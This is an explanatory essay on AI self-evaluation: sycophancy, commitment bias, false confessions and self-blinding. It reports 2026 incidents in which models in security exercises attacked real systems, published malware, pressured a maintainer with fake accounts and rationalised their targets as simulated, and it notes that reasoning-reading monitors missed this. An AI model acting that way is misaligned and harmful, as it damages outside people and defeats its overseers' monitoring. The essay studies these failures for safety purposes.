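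These differences reflect more than self-preference. Nova passed nearly every question in the second task, whoever wrote it, while its peers passed only 55.5% of Nova's questions. Nova's 43-point gap therefore mostly reflects general leniency.

General strictness is a less likely explanation for Claude's result. In the first task, Claude, GPT-4o and Nova passed an average of 97.8% of DeepSeek's questions. Even if GPT-4o and Nova passed all of them, Claude must have passed at least 93%, compared with 88% of its own. Claude's questions may have been slightly worse than DeepSeek's, but the other models rated them almost as highly.

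Grading its own work more harshly doesn't necessarily make Claude a better judge. Muhamed and colleagues had a person check only questions that all four models had passed, so nobody knows whether the ones Claude rejected were flawed. The models were also grading test questions, not safety decisions. If a model graded its own safety decisions as harshly, it might catch more of the unsafe ones, or it might only raise more false alarms.

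A developer doesn't need ground truth to measure how much the format changes a model's grades. The model takes an action, then grades it once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one. If it rates a branch deletion 2 out of 10 for risk in one and 8 in the other, at least one grade is wrong, though the comparison can't show which.

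## Standing by an earlier answer and yielding to the questioner

When someone asks a model to reconsider a grade, the model may stand by it because of choice-supportive bias, which is higher confidence in an answer merely because one has already given it. The model may also abandon a correct grade out of sycophancy, shifting its answer toward what the questioner seems to want, regardless of the evidence.

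Suppose a model grades the branch deletion as safe and the user asks, "Are you sure?" If the model repeats its grade, it may be right, or it may just be sticking to its earlier answer. If it now calls the deletion unsafe, it may be responding to the fact that the branches were shared, or only to the user sounding unhappy.

### Showing a model its own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured both distortions in one experiment. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options, adjusted to match how often it was right.

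A second prompt then repeated the question and varied three things:

- It either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- It reported that another model agreed, reported that it disagreed, or hid its advice.
- It gave the other model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%.

The other model did not exist, so the researchers could choose its advice and accuracy freely.

Averaged over all types of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With no advice and a visible answer, it never changed its answer. Seeing its own answer gave it no new information about the city, so its confidence should have stayed the same. Its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average when the answer was visible, and almost exactly right when the answer was hidden.

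The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as if the model had given it. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it was shown.

The bias depended on whose answer the model thought it was seeing. When the prompt said a different model had given the first answer, Gemma changed that answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their own visible answers, though all these models are now old.

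A model's answer to one question can also affect its answers to others. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" in the model's earlier turn, then asked a different question about chess. In 22 open models, the inserted word shifted the second answer, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one. Some of this may be reasonable, because the main test asked the model to play one person answering a survey, and a person's opinions tend to be related. But a reviewer that has just said the user authorised a deletion may be more likely to call the deletion safe, so a developer could ask the two questions in separate contexts.

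### How far advice should move a model

Suppose a model is 75% confident in answer B, and a source that is right 70% of the time says the answer is A. If B is right, the source had a 30% chance of saying A. If A is right, it had a 70% chance. Bayes's theorem gives

P(B is right | the source says A) = (0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 56%

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the source's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

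When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average, while supporting advice changed it by only 1.095 times. In the worked example, the ideal drop is about 19 points, from 75% to 56%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave the model only 27% confident in B, so it would switch to A.

Kumaran and colleagues also found the confidence below which Gemma usually gave in to opposing advice. The middle column below follows from Bayes's theorem.

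| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

Gemma usually followed an adviser that was only as accurate as a coin toss on two-option questions, unless Gemma was more than 77% confident in its own answer.

The two biases partly cancel out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 9 points too high when it could see that answer and 30 points too low when it couldn't. It switched answers in 39.2% of the visible cases and 85.0% of the hidden ones. A developer who hides a model's earlier grade but keeps the user's objection could therefore make the review worse.

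### "Are you sure?"

As Tran (2026) recounts in *Not One Belief*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that sycophancy was common across commercial assistants and traced it partly to human ratings that reward agreement. Philippe Laban and colleagues found the same year that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

Tran measured the effect of challenging a model's answer separately from the effect of suggesting another answer. On short factual questions, saying "I think that's wrong" led models to change some right answers but seldom to correct wrong ones. Suggesting an answer had a much larger effect, whether that answer was right or wrong. In one test, 81 of Qwen2.5 7B's answers were still wrong after it was asked once to answer again. Asking repeatedly corrected two of them and starting a new conversation corrected none, but telling the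 model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

A safety grade usually has only two possible verdicts, so a user who says that "safe" is wrong is also saying that the answer is "unsafe." Even an objection that doesn't name another answer might therefore have some of the same effect on the model as one that does.

Challenging a model's answer can do more good when the model has room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B with short and long limits on the length of its next reply.

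| Questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| General knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| School science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| School science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

The two small losses could be chance, but the gains are too large for that. The difference from Tran's results may be partly due to the questions, since reasoning can fix a slip but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

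These gains came from models that started with many wrong answers. In the running example, about 942 of the model's 1,000 safety grades are right and 58 are wrong. If a challenge had the effects in the second row of the table, it would correct about 25 wrong grades and turn about 128 right grades wrong. With the better rates in the last row, it would correct about 29 and turn about 34 right grades wrong. Either way, most of the changed grades would have been right before the challenge.

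An unchanged grade is weak evidence too that it was right. At the rates in the second row, a model would keep 86.4% of its right grades and 56.8% of its wrong ones, so keeping a grade would multiply those odds by only about 1.5.

Making a model less likely to change its answers isn't a good solution. When Lee altered Qwen3 4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. In that test the model had to answer without reasoning. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

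An apology also doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer. OLMo 2 7B began 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, but with the long reply limit it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers to general knowledge questions.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 wordings of a challenge, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", and found that more aggressive ones produced more agreement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models and found that an opinion swayed them most when the user presented it as shared with the model ("we think") and least when the user attributed it to another AI.

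*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same answer with and without a challenge, to separate the effect of pressure from ordinary variation. In one transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked through a 54-round calculation and chosen the correct side of a comparison. It kept that answer when asked only for its final answer. When the user said they were fairly confident in the other side, it announced a recalculation but showed no work, and gave a new, wrong value.

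### Confession and approval in a safety review

A user who asks "Was that unsafe?" may prompt a model to admit a mistake, and one who says "That was fine, wasn't it?" may prompt it to defend its decision. If the model is following the user's lead, both answers are equally sycophantic. No study seems to have put both questions to models about their own past safety decisions, but several have tested something similar.

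In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 model judges opposite questions about the same text, such as whether it was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of these texts, and on 10.7% of cases where it judged whether a response gave real help toward a prohibited goal.

When models contradicted themselves, their answers didn't always agree with the wording of the question. Llama models tended to say yes, but OpenAI's models leaned slightly toward no. A model that leans toward no will tend to defend its decision when asked if the decision was unsafe and condemn it when asked if it was fine, which is the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy.

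Newer models may also resist an obvious request for approval. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on personal choices such as naming a cat. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 percentage points less often when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?" Many other recent models also agreed less often, though the effect depended on the wording of the plain question.

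But the phrasing seems to cause this resistance. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the plain question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. If safety reviews work the same way, a model could be more likely to approve when asked "I've already signed this off. Was it safe?" than when asked "That was fine, wasn't it?" However, Parikh's questions had no right answers, and models may behave differently when there is evidence to weigh.

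The most direct evidence about confessions comes from agents accused of mistakes they didn't make. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) created 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct before someone blamed it for a later problem. The agent couldn't access the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Across 14 recent models, agents at least partly accepted between 3.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 68.7% (Qwen 3.5 9B) of the false accusations. A model scored these responses and matched expert labels in 85% of the runs that people checked.

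False confessions, like false alarms, can easily outnumber true ones when most decisions are safe. Suppose someone challenges all 1,000 decisions in the running example, and the model confesses to all 50 unsafe ones. If it also confessed to 3.5% of the 950 safe ones, about 60% of its confessions would be true. At Grok 4.5's rate of 29%, about 15% would be true. In practice, the rate of false confessions may be lower when the agent can check the facts.

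Some agents acted on false accusations more often than they accepted them in writing. Claude Opus 5 accepted 8.7% of the false accusations but damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

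Thirteen of the 14 models used the available evidence less when defending work they had just completed than when defending earlier work they had taken over, so having just done the work didn't make agents more stubborn. The commitment to earlier answers that Kumaran and colleagues found on geography questions may therefore do little to keep a model from yielding when accused.

In tests of two models, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent reversed verified work cut the rate of false confessions from 39.4% to 17.3%. But because every accusation was false, the experiment can't show whether the rule would also suppress true confessions. That matters because models can also deny too much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models understated their harmful behaviour when asked how they would behave in a described situation.

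Even a reviewer with no stake in the decision is sensitive to wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing only the judge's instructions could move the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) recommends asking moral questions in several wordings. A developer could ask separate copies of the model whether a decision was safe and whether it was unsafe, then have a person review any contradictions.

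### Hiding what might bias the grader

Another option is to tell the model to disregard the user's opinion. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested instructions like this on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over dishes, and gave the models both sides of each. They varied only the labels, so that each side was sometimes presented as the user's.

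The researchers measured support for a side in log-odds, where zero means no preference. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 higher on average when the position was the user's. With an instruction not to be sycophantic, its support was 5.94 lower when the position was the user's, so the model had become biased against the user. Telling it to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine not knowing, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

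The same instructions also failed in decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Here the researchers could compare each answer with the model's answer to a version that left out race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blinded answers by 3.85 on average. When the prompt told the model to imagine not knowing the person's race and gender, the difference grew to 9.24.

In self-blinding, the model sends the question, without the biasing information, to a copy of itself in a fresh context and reads the copy's answer. The copy actually lacks that information, so the model doesn't have to imagine lacking it. In the disputes, the models rarely used self-blinding on their own, and they often left out information the copy needed. When the researchers supplied a properly blinded answer, GPT-4.1 followed it 79% of the time, and its bias became much smaller.

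GPT-4.1 still showed some bias, following the copy more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. Whatever the reason, a developer can avoid this bias by using the copy's verdict directly.

For the branch deletion, software could give the copy the facts but leave out both the earlier grade and the user's later complaint, since hiding only one could leave nothing to offset the bias from the other. It should also leave out the consequences of a bad grade. *Context Over Content* found that three model judges became more lenient when told that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining.

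But a complaint can contain evidence as well as pressure. If the user writes, "I can't believe you deleted those, my team was using them", removing the message also removes the most important information, that the branches were in use. Software could pass on only that claim, marked as unverified. But someone has to decide what counts as evidence, and a model that decides this after reading the complaint may already be biased.

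Self-blinding also can't give the copy knowledge that the original model lacks, so the copy may repeat the original mistake even if it hasn't seen the first grade or the complaint.

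## Justifying a course of action while it is under way

In most of the experiments on commitment and pressure, a model got one question and one chance to change its answer. An agent on a long task makes hundreds of decisions and often has to judge whether they are safe before the task is finished. If the correct verdict would mean stopping, its reasoning may drift toward a verdict that lets it continue.

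In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and defines it as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favour justifying one's actions. Suppose an agent is halfway through deleting old branches when it finds one that a colleague changed yesterday. It sees the date but decides that an automatic process probably made the change. If it would have read the same date as a sign of active work when it had nothing to delete, its reasoning is biased. It need not be lying, because it may believe its own argument. It would be lying if it realised that a colleague was using the branch but told the user that nobody was. If the server had displayed the wrong date and the agent had concluded from it that nobody was using the branch, that would be an honest error.

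An honest error should persist when the model isn't doing the task. If a copy of the model with nothing to delete also overlooks the branch, the task didn't cause the error. If the copy reads the date correctly, biased reasoning becomes more likely. Lying is harder to detect because that requires evidence that the model believed something other than what it said.

### Two attacks on real targets

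Two incidents in 2026 let investigators study this in detail. In both, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model released that June, was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. In one exercise, it published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In another, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

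Both exercises ran without the safeguards that normally block such actions, and in both the model could reach the real internet. In the Python case, a configuration error allowed this, although the prompt had said there was no internet access. In the other, the Institute had enabled access deliberately, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt on the software project caused no real-world harm.

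In both cases, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, which would have made the attacks part of the exercise. The targets were real, so these decisions have a verified answer, unlike most safety decisions. Investigators could therefore study how the model misjudged its own actions.

### The same evidence without the task

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence in the Python case. It showed fresh instances of the model each tool output without the rest of the transcript and asked whether the output pointed to a real or a simulated system. They classified 79% of the outputs as coming from a real system. During the task, the model had clearly labelled only 1.1% as signs of the real internet in its written reasoning. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

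The comparison is slightly unfair because only the fresh instances had to answer a question. An agent busy with a task may not comment on whether a website is real, even if it would answer correctly when asked. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if the model had privately judged all of the 27% of outputs where it didn't comment to be real, the total would have been only about 28%, 51 points below the fresh instances' figure.

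The 72% is harder to interpret. When the model wrote about "the simulated internet", it may have been repeating a label it had adopted earlier rather than assessing the latest output. The 72% may therefore reflect far fewer separate judgments than it seems to.

The fresh instances also lacked some relevant information. The original model had read that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation. Any single screen of a good simulation should look real, so a reasonable agent could agree that an output looked real and still conclude that it probably wasn't.

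That defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and a real system was only 1.2 times as likely as a simulated one to produce each output. If the outputs were independent, 26 would be enough to make a real system more likely than not, since 1.2²⁶ is about 114. They weren't fully independent, because one elaborate replica of the internet could explain many of them. But the model never systematically tested whether it was in such a replica.

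A second comparison involves an internal Anthropic research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, that attacked outside systems in a similar exercise after reasoning at length about whether the internet it had reached was real. During that reasoning, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. A separate instance that was given the same evidence piece by piece labelled 66% of it as real. Because the original model was already considering the question, this 35-point gap is probably a better indication of the bias than the 78-point gap for Mythos 5, though it comes from a different model.

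### Interrupting the task with a question

Anthropic also paused the transcript of the Python incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 the same question, whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model had committed itself to publishing the package, fewer than 100 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

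If someone had asked the model to grade itself more than a thousand actions before publication, it would usually have produced a warning. Just before publication, the same question would have produced a confident assurance that nothing real was at risk. The model had seen more evidence in between that it was on the real internet, so its answers should have moved the other way.

The software twice replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary. Admissions fell to near zero after the first summary, but jumped to about 40% after the second before settling at around 30%. A summary may remove some of the reasoning that biases a model, or it may keep the model's conclusion and drop the evidence against it.

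When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked to explain itself, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

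Continuing the attack was hard to reconcile with admitting that it might hurt someone. The model resolved this conflict by stopping or scaling back its actions in only 7% of cases, and by dropping the admission eight times as often. Sycophancy alone is a poor explanation for this, since many of the agents that Mao and colleagues accused of mistakes gave in and confessed.

Mythos 5 may not always have said what it thought. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that operators would not read, the model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. The evidence about the target was the same in both cases, so the answer depended partly on the supposed audience. But the model still denied any risk in most of its private answers, and the invitation to write privately might itself have encouraged speculation.

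Anthropic looked for hidden doubts with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's translation indicated a real environment. That would be a sign of lying if the tool were reliable, but its translations can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Biased reasoning is the better-supported explanation, though some of the model's answers contradicted each other and can't all have been honest reports.

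### Changing the evidence and repeating the instructions

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

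When the edited output included an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model always gave up its original route to publishing the package. However, it still looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of the replays.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

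Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. This would fit the laboratory finding that models stick to their earlier answers when those answers are visible to them. But the reminder also became less recent with each added turn, and models may give more weight to the latest message. Replacing the model's turns with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

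### Attacking while predicting harm

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, more closely compared what models said with what they did. They took the summary that Mythos 5 would have been working from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue its task in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the attack.

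With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued to prepare or attempt the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including some from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. When the researchers instead asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

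Only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Being able to judge an action correctly did not prevent it, as with benchmark agents that recognise their violations afterwards. Here, though, the models could have made the correct judgment before acting, from the same notes. The edited notes also still listed the attack among the next steps, so some models may have continued because they were following that plan, without any bias in how they read the evidence.

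### Why errors in one direction matter

Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the models' arguments about whether the maintainer was real and collected 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they found none that supported the opposite.

The most common justification, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who used an assistant would have the same file. In 34% of responses, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumed that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which was the point in question. In 12%, it inferred from dates in 2026 that the environment was fake, although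 the year really was 2026.

Careless reasoning should produce mistakes on both sides. A biased reasoner can look careful at every step and still reach the wrong conclusion by giving inconvenient evidence too little weight. We can write this as

log-odds after = log-odds before + F − wU

where F is the total strength of the evidence for the convenient conclusion, U is the total strength of the evidence against it, and w is the weight the reasoner gives to the inconvenient evidence. A fair reasoner has w = 1.

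Suppose the starting odds are even and there are ten independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds one way or the other. Seven suggest that the target is real and three that it is simulated. A fair reasoner ends up with odds of 16 to 1 (2⁷⁻³) that the target is real. A reasoner that gives the seven inconvenient pieces a quarter of their proper weight ends up with odds of about 2.4 to 1 that it is simulated.

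A reasoner can even give evidence negative weight, by counting evidence against a conclusion as evidence for it. After finding many real websites, Mythos 5 wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". If both crude and convincing surroundings count as signs of a simulation, no finding can count against that conclusion, and the result of the inquiry is no better as evidence than Roxanne's log of gauge readings.

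However, one-sided errors don't prove a motive. Someone who sincerely starts from a false assumption will also tend to make bad arguments for it rather than against it, and Mythos 5 had reasons to expect simulated systems in a security exercise. The researchers may also have been quicker to notice bad arguments for the conclusion they knew was false.

Calling the reasoning motivated requires evidence that the errors depend on what the model is trying to do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also made more of them as the attack went on, even with all 16 clarifications in its notes. What it saw during the attack didn't justify the increase. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs and judged that it counted against a connection between the maintainer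 and the exercise in 18, and supported one in only a single run.

A stronger test would change which conclusion allows the task to continue, to see whether the errors change direction. No experiment in either investigation did exactly this, but another incident Anthropic examined comes close. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, and said so 89% of the time when asked. It could continue without believing the company was simulated, because it had concluded that the company was part of the exercise. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none.

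Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 made different factual errors that led to the same conclusion, that they could continue. This pattern fits motivated reasoning well, but a selection effect may contribute to it. A model that mistakes a simulated company for a real one and stops does no damage, so nobody investigates it as an incident.

In replays, Anthropic also changed the internal research model's incentives without changing the evidence. The model had lost access to its intended target when the machine shut down. Revised instructions let it end the task without penalty if it explained why it couldn't finish, and it always did so within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. This supports the idea that pressure to finish led to the attack, but the experiment didn't measure whether the model would also have read the evidence more fairly.

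### Limits of the replays

The replay environments really were simulated, so a model that called the maintainer simulated was right about the replay, even if its arguments would have been wrong in the original incident. A model that noticed signs of the simulation might also have attacked more readily than it would attack a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. In 89% of runs in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

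A model may also look safer because it suspects that its behaviour, rather than its hacking skill, is being tested, and so refuses to attack. In the same 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

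Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This test was also simulated. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that test awareness has continued to rise. According to Anthropic's measurements, it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

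A model can also have a low attack rate because attacks are difficult. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. It might have acted differently if the attack had been easier.

Both investigations also rely heavily on models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and on other models to classify that text. Anthropic's staff read many of the classified passages but couldn't check them all. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

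### Reviewers who believe the reasoning

A second model may be less likely to catch the bias if it can read the first model's reasoning. Anthropic tested this with one of its monitoring systems, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads transcripts after the event and a filter checks what it flags. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the commands and their results.

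The monitor had accepted the reasoning of the model under review that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed. It may have been able to judge attacks on real people sensibly, but it relied on that model for the disputed fact. A different model offers little protection as a reviewer if it accepts the first model's account of the situation. Their errors are then correlated because the reviewer has read the first model's argument, even if the two would have judged the raw evidence differently.

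Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model described the harm it had done in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the commands and results, perhaps because the harm was hard to see in them.

Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code, which doesn't read the agent's prose, shows a similar difference between cases. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. These figures don't include false alarms on legitimate exercises, so they don't show whether hiding the reasoning makes a monitor better overall. A developer could run the monitor with and without the agent's reasoning and examine the cases where the verdicts differ.

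People can make the monitor's mistake too. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Axios accordingly reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Mythos 5 had published its package "believing it was part of a simulation". The main evidence for that belief was that the model repeatedly said so in its reasoning.

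Anthropic withdrew the conclusion in September, after the experiments with fresh instances, interruptions and edited transcripts. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. The UK Institute had been more cautious about its own case. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the Institute was not yet sure when the agent had understood it was acting in the real world.

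Anthropic's July conclusion was a human judgment, but it relied on a model's account of its own conduct. If the models had sincerely believed they were in a simulation, the test environment would have been mainly at fault. Their explanation therefore affected how serious the incidents seemed, and nobody could tell from it alone whether it was biased.

### A model that admitted its bias

The internal research model criticised its reasoning much more readily. After it had decided that the internet was a replica, Anthropic told it that it had treated evidence of a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence to the contrary, then asked whether this was biased. The model at least partly agreed every time, and fully agreed 60% of the time. In one answer, it wrote that it had held evidence that the internet was real to an impossibly high standard while accepting the opposing evidence at face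 value.

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 at a key point in its own transcript, it admitted bias only about 23% of the time. The internal model admitted it every time, but that doesn't prove self-knowledge. The question described the bias in detail and invited the model to agree, and models sometimes admit to mistakes they haven't made. To test whether the admission reflected self-knowledge, Anthropic would need to make the same accusation about a transcript in which the model had weighed the evidence fairly.

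Admitting the bias also didn't usually lead the model to correct its conclusion. In only 28% of its answers did it go on to say that the environment was real.

The model could also state the right rule without applying it, so a reviewer who asked only about the rule would have found little to worry about. When Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model answered no in 225 of 300 cases. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

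In the original run, the internal model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

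## Training a model on its own grades

A wrong self-grade normally affects only the decision under review. But if developers train the model on its grades, a grading error can change how the model behaves afterward.

A developer can train a model on its own grades in two main ways. One is to use the grades to choose or rewrite the model's responses, then train the model to imitate the results. The other is to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. Either way, a model that wrongly approves its deletion of shared branches becomes more likely to delete them again.

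In the running example, the model flags 40 of its 50 unsafe decisions and 48 of its 950 safe ones. Suppose training stopped it from making the kinds of decision it flags and changed nothing else. It would then make 10 unsafe decisions instead of 50, but it would also stop making 48 safe ones, perhaps by refusing harmless requests. It would grade all its remaining decisions as safe, including the 10 unsafe ones, so its sensitivity would fall from 80% to zero even though its grading standards hadn't changed.

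### Constitutional AI

Much of this practice goes back to a method from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and took these steps:

1. They gave the assistant a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
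2. They asked it to criticise its response. It wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. They asked it to rewrite the response, and it advised against the hacking. They collected four rounds of criticism and revision for each prompt, each guided by a principle drawn at random from a list.
4. They trained a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.
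5. The new model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a "feedback model" judged which was less harmful according to a randomly chosen principle.
6. They trained a reward model to predict these judgments, together with people's judgments of helpfulness.
7. They used the reward model's scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

People supplied no labels for harmlessness, but their judgment entered at almost every stage.

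| Stage | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Starting assistant | Feedback on which answers were more helpful |
| Harmful prompts | 42,496 prompts (a model wrote another 140,335) |
| Criticism and revision | 16 principles and some worked examples |
| Choosing between responses | 16 principles and some worked examples |
| Reward model | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness |
| Final evaluation | Over 18,000 comparisons of the finished models |

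Only the criticism and revision were strictly self-grading, because the feedback model was usually a language model that had not been trained as an assistant.

Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the researchers had told them to prefer responses that explained an objection over equally harmless ones that dodged the question. The earlier crowdworkers who labeled the other assistant's training data had rewarded dodging, which put that assistant at a disadvantage in the comparison.

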